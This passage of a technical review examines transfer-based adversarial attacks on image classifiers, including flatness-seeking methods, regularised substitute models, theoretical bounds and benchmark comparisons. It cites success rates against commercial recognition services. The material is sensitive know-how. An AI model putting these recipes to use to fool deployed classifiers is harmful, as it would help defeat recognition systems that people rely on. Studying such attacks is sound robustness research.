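Another way to find a flat maximum is to penalise steep slopes. Writing $z=x+\delta$ for the attacked image and $J(z)$ for the substitute's loss on it, Ge and colleagues start from

$$\max_{z}\;\Big[J(z)-\lambda\max_{z'\in B_\zeta(z)}\big\|\nabla J(z')\big\|_2\Big],$$

where $B_\zeta(z)$ contains the images within a distance $\zeta$ of $z$. The penalty has to cover a neighbourhood because the gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp. Within 0.4 of the two peaks in the example, the steepest slopes are 42.9 and 5.5. The flat peak then wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.053.

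Ge and colleagues call their attack PGN, for "penalizing gradient norm". *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the same objective for a separate attack, GNP ("gradient norm penalty").

Climbing this objective requires the gradient of a gradient's length, which involves the Hessian $H$. At a single point,

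$$\nabla\big(J-\lambda\|\nabla J\|_2\big)=\nabla J+\lambda Hv,\qquad v=-\frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|_2}.$$

For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, $H$ has about 72 billion entries. But the attacker needs only the product $Hv$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in direction $v$. Two gradients a short distance $\alpha$ apart give an estimate:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla J(z+\alpha v)-\nabla J(z)}{\alpha}.$$

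Substituting this and writing $\beta=\lambda/\alpha$ leaves a weighted average of two ordinary gradients:

$$(1-\beta)\,\nabla J(z)+\beta\,\nabla J(z+\alpha v).$$

Since $v$ points toward lower loss, the second gradient comes from a slightly weakened version of the image. Each use of this shortcut requires computing two gradients.

PGN replaces the search for the steepest neighbour with random sampling. At each step the attacker draws 20 points within $3\epsilon$ of the current image, applies the two-gradient formula at each with $\beta=0.5$, and feeds the average into a momentum update. That takes 40 gradients per step, or 400 over the usual ten steps.

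PGN resembles other attacks at the extreme values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0$, the attacker averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image, much like the noise-averaged attack that Wang, Ren and colleagues tested in 2020. At $\beta=1$, the attacker uses only the gradients one step downhill, which resembles RAP with a single inner step and random starting points. PGN's success could therefore come as much from averaging as from the penalty.

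Ge and colleagues tested the penalty with only one random neighbour per step. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, it raised average success on seven targets by 5.3% for I-FGSM and 7.2% for MI-FGSM. They took this as strong support for their assumption that flatter examples tend to transfer better. The experiment shows that the penalty helps, but this is weaker evidence for the assumption because the experiment does not compare the flatness of images that transferred with that of images that failed.

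### Maximin expected flatness

Qiu and colleagues separate attacks that guard against the worst nearby point, such as RAP and PGN, from attacks that average over the neighbourhood, such as FEM and TPA. They ran these four attacks for 100 steps on 100 images and measured the similarity between successive gradients, where 1 means the same direction. The mean similarity was 0.10 for RAP, 0.25 for PGN, 0.38 for FEM and 0.88 for TPA. Transfer had stopped improving for both kinds of attack. Qiu and colleagues interpret the results as showing that worst-case attacks keep jumping between steep spots, while averaging attacks settle too early on mediocre plateaus.

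Their own attack, Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), combines the two criteria:

$$\max_{z}\;\min_{c\in B_\gamma(z)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z'\in B_\xi(c)}\big[J(z')\big].$$

The attacker looks for an image $z$ such that even the worst small neighbourhood near it, with centre $c$, has a high average loss.

The algorithm is simpler than the objective. The attacker draws 20 random points within $2\epsilon$ of the current image and moves each a short distance, $0.15\epsilon$, in a direction meant to lower the loss. The attacker then computes one gradient at each moved point and averages the results for a momentum update. To choose the downhill direction, the attacker reuses gradients from the previous step, so MEF needs 20 gradients per step where PGN needs 40. (The printed pseudocode adds this short move where the objective calls for subtracting it.)

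| Attack | What the attacker maximises | Gradients per step | Steps | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Lowest loss nearby | 9, or 1 before the late start | 400 | About 2,800 |
| PGN | Loss minus a penalty on nearby slopes | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| MEF, half cost | Lowest neighbourhood average nearby | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| MEF, full cost | Lowest neighbourhood average nearby | 20 | 20 | 400 |

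The algorithm also reverses the order of the two operations. The objective specifies a wide search for the worst neighbourhood and a local average within it, whereas the algorithm makes a short downhill move from each point and then averages over a wide region. This is probably fortunate, because a true worst-case search within $2\epsilon$ would, as with RAP, reach the clean photograph.

Qiu and colleagues also tried solving the inner problem more carefully, with one to four freshly computed downhill steps, but this slowed convergence and lowered transfer. On 100 images, the careful versions reached success rates of 84% to 90% after 100 steps, while their scheme that needs less computation reached 90% to 98% within ten. This counts against the explanation that these attacks transfer because they are protected against the worst neighbour, since finding a worse neighbour should then have helped.

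### A bound on the target's loss

A proof of the link has to account for the target being a different model from the substitutes. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues start from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a trained model's expected error on new data by its training error plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. They treat the substitutes as the training data, as Yao and colleagues do in their bound.

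The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem assumes that training and test samples, here the substitute and target models, come from the same distribution. Zheng and colleagues give ResNet-50 and ViT as a counterexample, since the two differ in architecture and training strategy even when they share training data. They therefore apply PAC-Bayes only to new models from the substitutes' distribution, $P_S$, and add a separate term for the distance to the targets' distribution, $P_T$.

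Let $R_T(z)$ be the attack's expected failure on targets, so lower is better for the attacker, and let $\hat R_S(z)$ be its average failure on the $K$ substitutes in hand. With high probability over the choice of substitutes,

$$R_T(z)\le\hat R_S(z)+\underbrace{\max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(z+\nu)-\hat R_S(z)}_{\text{sharpness}}+\frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\|P_S)+c_2r+C_K .$$

In words, an attack has a low risk on targets if it works on the substitutes, keeps working when the image changes slightly, and uses substitutes that resemble the targets. The discrepancy $D$ covers only images whose risk on the substitutes' distribution is at most $r$, because the attacker has no use for other images. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ trade off the discrepancy against $r$ and must satisfy a condition on the loss.

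The confidence term $C_K$ accounts for having only $K$ substitutes:

$$C_K=\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log K}{d}}\big)^2\Big)+\log\frac K\eta+\tilde O(1)}{2(K-1)}} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\eta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With one substitute the denominator is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee in the setting where attackers most often use RAP, PGN and MEF. For a loss scaled between 0 and 1, the bound is useful only if this term is below 1. With $d=150{,}528$ and $\rho=\epsilon$, the term exceeds 16 for 100 substitutes and falls below 1 only for more than 26,000. A larger $\rho$ shrinks this term but makes the sharpness term cover a wider region.

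The discrepancy raises a different problem. In the simplest version of the bound, for a loss between 0 and 1, it is

$$D=\sup_{z'}\big|R_T(z')-R_S(z')\big| ,$$

taken over the images that fool the substitutes. This is the largest possible gap between target and substitute risk, so the bound adds the worst gap to the substitute risk. Computing it requires the targets' losses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the term is intractable when the targets are unavailable and use it only as a guide to choosing substitutes. An attacker facing an unknown target cannot calculate the bound.

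Even a computable upper bound on the target's risk would not prove that flatness causes transfer, because lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the risk. An adversarial image in a sharper region of the loss surface may still transfer better than one in a flatter region, even if both work equally well on the substitutes.

Qiu and colleagues have a theorem of their own with a similar weakness. It bounds the difference between two models' losses using the flatness of both surfaces and the average difference between them, but it measures these around the clean image, which the attacker cannot change. Centring the argument on the attacked image $z$ instead gives a simple inequality for random nearby images $z'$:

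$$|J_t(z)-J_s(z)|\le\mathbb{E}|J_s(z')-J_s(z)|+\mathbb{E}|J_t(z')-J_s(z')|+\mathbb{E}|J_t(z')-J_t(z)| .$$

The attacker can directly reduce only the first of the three averages, the loss variation on the substitute model. Qiu and colleagues call minimising it "both necessary and sufficient" for better transfer in practice, but an upper bound does not show that it is either necessary or sufficient.

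They also argue that variation in the loss matters more than variation in its derivatives, because the derivative terms are multiplied by powers of the perturbation's size, which they assume is far below 1. The per-pixel limit of 16/255 is that small. But their proof measures derivatives by Euclidean length, and a perturbation within that limit can reach a Euclidean length of 32 over 268,203 pixel values.

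### Different reverse perturbations for different models

Zheng and colleagues built the DRAP attack around both the sharpness and discrepancy terms. To make the substitutes more likely to cover an unknown target, they combine ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both convolutional and transformer-like networks. For each of these four types, they save several sets of weights while training at a constant learning rate, which yields related models with somewhat different predictions.

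Plain RAP, applied to such a collection, would look for one reverse perturbation that weakens the attack on all the models together. Models with different weaknesses pull that perturbation in conflicting directions, so it ends up weak against each of them. DRAP gives every substitute $f_k$ its own:

$$\max_z\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\min_{\|n_k\|_\infty\le\rho}J\big(f_k(z+n_k),y\big).$$

The attacker goes through the substitutes one at a time, finding $n_k$ with a few inner steps and then updating the image. With $T$ inner steps, each update requires $T+1$ gradient computations on a single model. DRAP also keeps RAP's late start and adds momentum.

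Zheng and colleagues compared their attack with 23 others and report significant gains on both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. In their ablation, seeking flatness and diversifying the substitutes each improved transfer. Diversity helps by bringing the substitutes closer to the possible targets, which matters when interpreting the rest of the evidence. An attack whose substitutes include adversarially trained models should do better against adversarially trained targets whether or not its final image lies on a flat maximum.

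*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* pairs flatness with a different second condition for ensembles, that the image be close to a local optimum of each substitute model. A point on a broad plateau between several models' optima would be in a flat region but not close to those optima.

### Whether flatter examples transfer better

Qiu and colleagues published enough measurements to check the link between flatness and transfer across methods. For each attacked image, they drew 128 random neighbours within 32/255 and averaged the absolute change in the substitute's loss. They measured the change in the gradient the same way. The table gives both figures for attacks on ResNet-50, along with the average success rate on the seven ordinary convolutional targets in their main comparison. Lower values of the two change measures mean a flatter surface.

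| Attack | Loss variation | Gradient variation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEF, half cost | 2.20 | 0.26 | 92.8% |
| MEF, full cost | 2.34 | 0.10 | 96.3% |
| APP | 2.41 | 0.47 | 87.4% |
| TPA | 2.71 | 0.18 | 69.9% |
| PGN | 2.93 | 0.37 | 89.8% |
| FEM | 12.20 | 0.55 | 91.2% |
| RAP | 15.98 | 0.45 | 77.3% |
| VNI | 23.04 | 0.41 | 82.5% |
| EMI | 25.57 | 0.45 | 80.9% |
| VMI | 29.03 | 0.49 | 79.6% |
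| GNP | 50.49 | 0.53 | 77.1% |

VNI, EMI and VMI refine momentum but do not explicitly seek flatness. APP, like FEM, maximises the average loss in a neighbourhood, while TPA works on the average size of the gradient.

Qiu and colleagues say that these measurements confirm a "strong correlation" between flatness and transfer. If attacks with less loss variation always transferred better, the rank correlation would be −1. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it is −0.63 across the eleven rows, which cover ten methods because MEF appears twice. For the other three substitutes, ResNet-101, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, it is −0.57, −0.46 and −0.66. Without the two MEF rows, the ResNet-50 correlation weakens to −0.33. The correlation between gradient variation and transfer is only −0.26 over all eleven rows.

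TPA is the clearest exception, as it is flatter than PGN on both measures but transfers 20 points less often. Without it, the ResNet-50 correlation would strengthen to −0.87. Qiu and colleagues' account of averaging attacks suggests that TPA ends up in a flat region where the loss is low. If so, its weaker transfer would fit the view that a maximum has to be high as well as flat. Their tables do not give the attacks' losses on the substitute, which would show whether it does.

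Two other comparisons suggest that the details of optimisation matter more than the stated objective. Qiu and colleagues list GNP and PGN under the same objective, yet GNP produces the least flat images in the table and PGN some of the flattest. The most likely reason is that PGN averages over 20 widely spread samples. FEM and APP also share an objective. FEM's loss varies five times as much as APP's, but FEM transfers better.

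The choice of radius may also favour MEF. It samples points within $2\epsilon$, or 32/255, the same radius at which Qiu and colleagues measured flatness, while PGN samples within 48/255 and RAP searches within 16/255. Each row is also a whole attack with its own step count and sampling scheme, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of flatness. A better test would compare images that have the same loss on the substitute but different flatness.

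### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that earlier attacks can mistake a small plateau for a flat maximum. They describe RAP as controlling zeroth-order flatness, the largest drop in attack loss within a radius $\xi$, and PGN as controlling first-order flatness, the steepest gradient in that region:

$$\Psi_0(z)=\max_{z'\in B_\xi(z)}\big[J(z)-J(z')\big],\qquad \Psi_1(z)=\xi\max_{z'\in B_\xi(z)}\|\nabla J(z')\|_2 .$$

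In their view, RAP gets stuck in poor regions when its radius or search steps are too small. PGN can settle on a locally flat area with steep losses around it, which they call deceptive flatness. They suspect that such areas come from unstable training of the substitute or from saturated parts of the loss function, where the gradient vanishes.

Their remedy penalises a weighted sum of both measures:

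$$\max_z\;J(z)-\lambda\big[w\,\Psi_0(z)+(1-w)\,\Psi_1(z)\big].$$

Taken literally, the first measure, $\Psi_0$, adds no protection beyond $\Psi_1$. If $\xi$ is a Euclidean distance, the loss cannot fall by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope, so $\Psi_0\le\Psi_1$ and a small $\Psi_1$ guarantees a small $\Psi_0$. Steep edges inside the radius would already raise $\Psi_1$, and neither measure covers edges outside it.

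The remedy makes more sense for an attacker who samples a few points instead of finding the true maximum. Consider a one-dimensional plateau of height 9 that extends 0.3 either side of its centre and then drops linearly to zero over the next 0.05. A shift of 0.4 would ruin an attack at the centre. If the attacker draws a random point within 0.5 of the centre, it has only a 10% chance of landing on a slope. It has another 30% chance of landing on the flat floor beyond, where the gradient penalty is zero but the loss is 9 lower than at the centre. Checking the loss therefore reveals the edge in 40% of draws, four times as often as checking the gradient. PGN already has some of this protection because its simplified objective also includes the loss at the sampled point.

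Zhang and colleagues turned the objective into an attack that corrects for changes in the gradient's sign during optimisation and draws more varied samples. They report that it found flatter regions than six earlier attacks, transferred better across architectures and did better against Baidu's commercial image-recognition service. Because the attack changes the sampling as well as the penalty, its overall advantage does not show that deceptive flatness limited the earlier methods. In their preliminary experiment, images with a lower adversarial loss on a target fooled that target more often, but this is nearly true by definition and does not address the question either.

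Others have extended the idea of flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) argues that RAP and PGN neglect the higher-order shape of the loss surface, and builds an objective from the surface's curvature. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, measure the loss around a nearby low point and along the whole path to it from the current image. A path can cross a steep edge that a few random samples would miss, so this measure could also help with small plateaus.

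## Regularising the substitute instead of the attack

RAP, PGN and MEF all search for a flat region of a fixed loss surface. An attacker can instead change the surface by training the substitute so that its loss varies less between similar images, and then run an ordinary attack on the substitute.

### Penalties on slope and curvature

In *LRS*, short for "Lipschitz Regularized Surrogate", Wu, Luo and Wunsch fine-tune an existing classifier to have a smoother loss. A loss $\ell$ is locally Lipschitz around an image if some constant $L_c$ satisfies

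$$|\ell(x_1)-\ell(x_2)|\le L_c\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

for every pair of images near it. The smallest such number is the local Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth loss is the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. If it is small, an adversarial image with a high loss has neighbours whose losses are nearly as high.

Wu and colleagues offer two training objectives, one for the slope and one for the curvature:

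$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_1\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|_2^2,\qquad \ell(x,y)+\lambda_2\|\nabla_x^2\ell(x,y)\|_2^2 .$$

PGN also penalises the slope, but it does so by changing the image. Here the attacker adjusts the substitute's weights using ordinary training photographs. The first penalty controls the slope at those photographs, but an attack ends some distance from them. The second limits how fast the slope can grow over that distance, which may be why it gives better transfer.

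The attacker starts from a pre-trained network and fine-tunes it for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Like PGN, the method estimates derivatives by comparing nearby points. With $d=\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$ and a small step $h$, the first penalty becomes

$$\lambda_1\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd,y)-\ell(x,y)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

The second penalty compares the gradients at the two points in the same way. Moving along $d$ raises the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, not the gradient's Euclidean length. In practice, the first penalty therefore limits how much a single FGSM step can raise the loss, so it is closely related to adversarial training.

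The table gives results for a ResNet-50 substitute on ImageNet, attacked with 50 steps of plain I-FGSM (called PGD in the paper). The limit $\epsilon$ was 8/255 for the ordinary targets and 16/255 for the defended ones. The last column gives an estimate of the Lipschitz constant of the model's output.

| Substitute | Ten ordinary targets | Six defended targets | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
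| Unchanged | 27.7% | 3.9% | 977 |
| Slope penalty | 63.7% | 27.7% | 58 |
| Curvature penalty | 66.9% | 29.4% | 53 |
| Both | 69.6% | 31.4% | 50 |

The averages for ordinary targets were calculated from the individual scores. The paper's printed averages for the regularised substitutes are up to 0.9 points higher. The slope penalty alone only just beats the strongest rival attack in the comparison, an intermediate-feature method that ran on the unchanged ResNet-50 and averaged 62.9%.

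On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet substitute, white-box success stayed above 99.7% under every version of the method. Attacked images reached a much lower loss on the regularised DenseNet than on the original, but a higher loss on the ResNet-18 target, which is the trade-off expected of a regulariser. The lower loss on the substitute is weak evidence because the penalty directly limits how far that loss can rise, but the target did not change, so its higher loss is stronger evidence.

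### Sharpness-aware training and weight decay

*LRS* smooths the loss as the image changes. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, instead smoothed it as the weights change. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. Each step updates the weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha\left[\nabla L\!\left(w_t+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}\right)+\lambda w_t\right].$$

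SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the training loss $L$, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. The last term, $\lambda w_t$, is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Both regularise the model, but only SAM's update depends on the loss at nearby weights.

The average success rates below are for ResNet-50 as the substitute, with $\epsilon=4/255$ and ten targets. Training compute is relative to a full run of ordinary training.

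| Training of the substitute | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77 and 0.36 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4 and 8 |
| SAM, large radius | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2 |
| Best SAM variant | 53.1% | 85.7% | 2 |

SAM originally used a radius of $\rho=0.05$ to improve accuracy, but Gubri and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a much larger radius, which they give as 0.3 in the text and 0.4 in the appendix. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the original radius raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.3%, while the larger one lowered it to 67.9% but improved transfer further. A better fit to the data therefore cannot explain the gain in transfer.

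Stronger weight decay did not improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths of decay. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 transferred best at the strength used to train the targets, and ResNet-18 did best with a weaker one. A plausible explanation is that ResNets normalise the output of each layer, so shrinking a layer's weights barely changes what it computes and need not smooth the loss. Matching the targets' training may also make the substitute more like them, which affects transfer separately from smoothness.

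The same experiments cast doubt on a popular explanation of why early stopping of the substitute's training improves transfer. Earlier researchers had found this effect and proposed that networks first learn robust features, which survive small perturbations, and only later learn brittle ones. If so, the transfer of a substitute trained only on brittle features should keep improving with longer training. Gubri and colleagues trained a substitute on a version of CIFAR-10 altered to contain mostly brittle features, and its transfer peaked and declined much like that of an ordinary substitute.

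Transfer was more closely linked to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a run of 150 epochs, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the rate fell tenfold. Moving the reduction to a different epoch moved the peak with it, and a constant rate produced no peak. The sharpness of the loss around the weights dropped at the same moments, then slowly rose as transfer declined.

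Transfer fell late in training even as accuracy on test images improved, so the substitute was not overfitting its training photographs in the usual sense. Early stopping seems to work because it ends training before the weights settle into a sharp region of the loss surface. SAM avoids such regions and can train to the end, and it beat early stopping by 28.8 points on ImageNet.

Seeking flatness around the image still helps when the substitute has been trained for flatness in its weights. On ImageNet, RAP raised success from 17.8% to 26.2% with the ordinary substitute and from 48.8% to 56.2% with the SAM substitute. The gains are nearly equal, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different faults. Input diversity reached 47.0% with the ordinary substitute and 72.5% with SAM, but in Jiang and Chen's tests it reduced transfer from an adversarially trained substitute. The benefit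 of combining a regularised attack with a regularised substitute may therefore depend on how the attacker smoothed the substitute.

### Smoothness against similarity

The budget in adversarial training limits how far the developer perturbs each training image. Models with a small budget make better substitutes than ordinary ones, but a large budget removes the benefit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained this rise and fall through two quantities. For a substitute $f$ and a target $g$, they are

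$$\sigma_f=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2\ell_f)\big],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x\ell_f\cdot\nabla_x\ell_g}{\|\nabla_x\ell_f\|_2\,\|\nabla_x\ell_g\|_2}\right].$$

The first is the average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the sharpest curvature of the loss. A lower value means a smoother model. The second is the average cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients.

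A very short step along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by a fraction of the largest increase possible for a step of that length. This fraction equals the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. The cosine averaged 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, so the attacker gets about 14% of the best possible increase. Smoothness determines how far the attacker can move before that gradient direction stops being useful.

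Adversarial training affects both the substitute's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target. If a training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input. Training against such perturbations therefore penalises curvature, and a larger budget penalises it more. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness improved steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined as the budget grew. At small budgets the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, but larger budgets add little smoothness.

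They attribute the declining similarity to a shift in the training data. Perturbed images differ from natural photographs, so the substitute learns from a different distribution than the target did. To test this, they trained substitutes with data augmentations such as mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels. Similarity fell, and strong mixup reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=4/255$ from 55.2% to 19.1%. Cutmix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, reduced it to 13.1%. In most cases, these augmentations also made the CIFAR-10 models less smooth, so the shift in data may not explain the whole drop.

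This result reinforces the finding on weight decay. The strong augmentations that left the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy produced the worst substitutes. Regularisation that helps a model classify new photographs therefore does not necessarily make attacks built on that model transfer better to other models.

Across the substitutes tested, smoothness and similarity together explained between 69% and 92% of the variance in attack success, depending on the dataset, target and perturbation limit. Similarity usually had the stronger correlation. On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more as the limit grew, which would make sense if it keeps the gradient useful over longer distances. The regressions used the same models that suggested the theory. The similarity measure also uses the target's gradients, so an attacker cannot compute it, and it would be expected to predict success against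 that target.

### Which training to use

Because the target is unknown, Zhang and colleagues compared substitutes from different training methods with one another. Substitutes trained with SAM aligned better with those from every other method than ordinarily trained ones did, while penalties on input gradients gave the smoothest models. They therefore recommend combining SAM with a penalty on either the slope of the loss, similar to the one in *LRS*, or the slopes of the class scores, known as the input Jacobian.

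The table averages their untargeted success rates over four target models per dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The cosines are for CIFAR-10 models.

| Training of the substitute | Cosine with VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=4/255$ | ImageNette, $\epsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 55.2% | 27.1% |
| Loss-slope penalty | 0.139 | 59.5% | 67.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 74.2% | 69.8% |
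| SAM | 0.196 | 75.9% | 52.1% |
| SAM and loss-slope penalty | 0.153 | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 81.0% | 77.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the five regularised substitutes rank in the same order by cosine similarity as by attack success. Adding the loss-slope penalty to SAM lowered success by 14 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it greatly on ImageNette. SAM with the Jacobian penalty is the safer choice because it was best on one dataset and within a point of the best on the other.

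The pattern also appeared on commercial services. With $\epsilon=8/255$, untargeted attacks on Alibaba Cloud succeeded on 18.6% of images when crafted on an ordinary substitute, 35.0% when crafted on one adversarially trained with a small budget, and 15.6% when the training budget was five times larger. At 16/255, the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the heavily trained substitute now outperformed the ordinary one. SAM with the loss-slope penalty reached 93.4%. Gains on Amazon's service were smaller, from 13.4% to 28.4% at 16/255.

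### Adversarially trained substitutes in 2025

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested adversarially trained substitutes on a larger scale. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers, and paired them with ordinary pre-trained versions. The transfer tests used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, with 2,000 ImageNet validation images, two from each class. The attack used $\epsilon=16/255$ and combined momentum with integrated gradients, which average gradients over copies of the image at increasing brightness.

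The table shows the target models' average accuracy on the attacked images, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The first row is the average of the paper's listed accuracies on clean images.

| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| From ordinary substitutes | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| From adversarially trained substitutes | 26.6% | 13.2% |

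Attacks from adversarially trained substitutes were more effective against both kinds of target, but by only 6 percentage points against ordinary targets and by 35 against adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues emphasise that these attacks left adversarially trained targets with 13.2% accuracy, though those targets also started from a lower accuracy. The attacks removed about 51 points from both kinds of target, which was 80% of clean accuracy for adversarially trained targets and 66% for ordinary ones.

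These results fit the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues had also found that adversarial training makes a substitute's gradients more like those of adversarially trained targets. Against a VGG-16 adversarially trained with a fairly large budget, the attack success rate rose from 22.5% with an ordinary substitute to 69.6% with a substitute trained the same way as the target.

The individual pairs in *Defense That Attacks* also support this. Against ordinary targets, the adversarially trained version of a substitute did worse than the standard version in only 5 of 32 pairings. Three of the five paired models from the same family: DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. A fourth was EfficientNet-B0 to MobileNetV3, whose design borrows from EfficientNet. Adversarial training can remove more similarity when the two models already resemble each other.

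The study cannot show the decline at large training perturbation limits, because all its adversarially trained models used the same limit, 2/255 per pixel. On the study's 224 by 224 images, a perturbation within that limit can have a Euclidean length of 3.0. The slight adversarial training in Gubri and colleagues' comparison used a Euclidean limit of 0.1 on ImageNet. The 2025 substitutes were therefore more than slightly robust and still transferred well, but the attacks had a large perturbation limit, at which smoothness should matter more.

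*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether more robust substitutes transfer better. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and selected one from each tenth of the ranking. Correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. With ten models, however, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, and a linear correlation can miss transfer that rises and then falls as robustness increases. The sample also had no undefended models, so the results don't show how transfer changes between no robustness and a little.

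Robustness may also be too coarse a criterion for choosing a substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends a substitute whose output is sensitive to only a compact set of pixels, because a target may smooth out or ignore other pixels that an attack relies on. It also warns that changing the substitute can by itself produce high success rates. Two attacks can therefore be compared fairly only if they use the same substitute.

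### What it costs

An attacker trains a regularised substitute once and can then use it for any number of images. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on one V100 graphics processor took roughly 20 minutes with the slope penalty, at about 2 minutes per epoch, and 50 minutes with the curvature penalty, at about 5 minutes per epoch. On ImageNet, ten epochs over the 1.28 million training images, at about three gradient computations per image for the slope penalty, come to 38 million gradient computations. PGN, which uses 400 gradients per image, could attack about 96,000 images with the same amount of computation. For a few hundred images, regularising the attack takes far less computation unless someone has already published a suitable substitute.

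SAM doubles the computation needed to train from scratch. A variant that computes the extra gradient only at every fifth step needs 1.23 times as much computation as ordinary training on ImageNet, but its success rate is only 34.9%, compared with 48.8% for full SAM. All these methods need training data, and Gubri and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same data as the target's developer. Different data could reduce gradient similarity and offset some of the gain from smoothing.

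Retraining very large models is often impractical, and their training data may be private. Training a model with 7 billion parameters using Adam, a common optimiser, typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, plus memory for the network's intermediate results. An attack that doesn't change the weights can store them at 2 bytes each, or 14 gigabytes. Attackers can avoid full retraining by randomly altering a detector's layers during the attack, or by making the attack imitate an attack on a robust substitute.

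## Re-testing the methods under one protocol

Most of the success rates cited so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, and those papers used different substitutes, targets and step counts. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) put more than 30 attacks into one benchmark so that they could be compared. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is larger and includes several of the flatness methods.

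### The design

Wang and colleagues attack 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set that many earlier papers used. They build each attack on ResNet-50 and test it on thirteen models. Eight are standard classifiers, made up of four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences: an adversarially trained classifier; randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image; and HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which clean the image before classification.

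Untargeted attacks may change each pixel by up to 16/255 and run for ten steps of 1.6/255. By default, MI-FGSM is the base attack for methods that change only the loss, the input or the substitute. The benchmark varies the method while keeping the images, the pixel limit and usually the substitute fixed, so an easier target or a looser limit cannot explain a higher score.

### Variance tuning and OPS

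Variance tuning, from 2021, is the baseline against which Wang and colleagues judge later gradient-based attacks. The "variance" is the difference between the average gradient near the current image and the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\big[\nabla J(x')\big]-\nabla J(x).$$

Variance tuning adds $V(x)$ to the current gradient before the momentum update. If both come from the same image, $\nabla J(x)$ cancels and only the neighbourhood average remains. The sum is approximately that average when $V$ comes from the preceding step. Variance tuning is therefore very close to averaging gradients over noisy copies, and *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as an input augmentation.

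OPS, short for "Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization", adds random transformations to the noise. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives pseudocode for a variant. At each step, the attacker draws $N_e$ noise patterns $\delta$ and, for each of them, $N_p$ image transformations $o$. The attacker then averages

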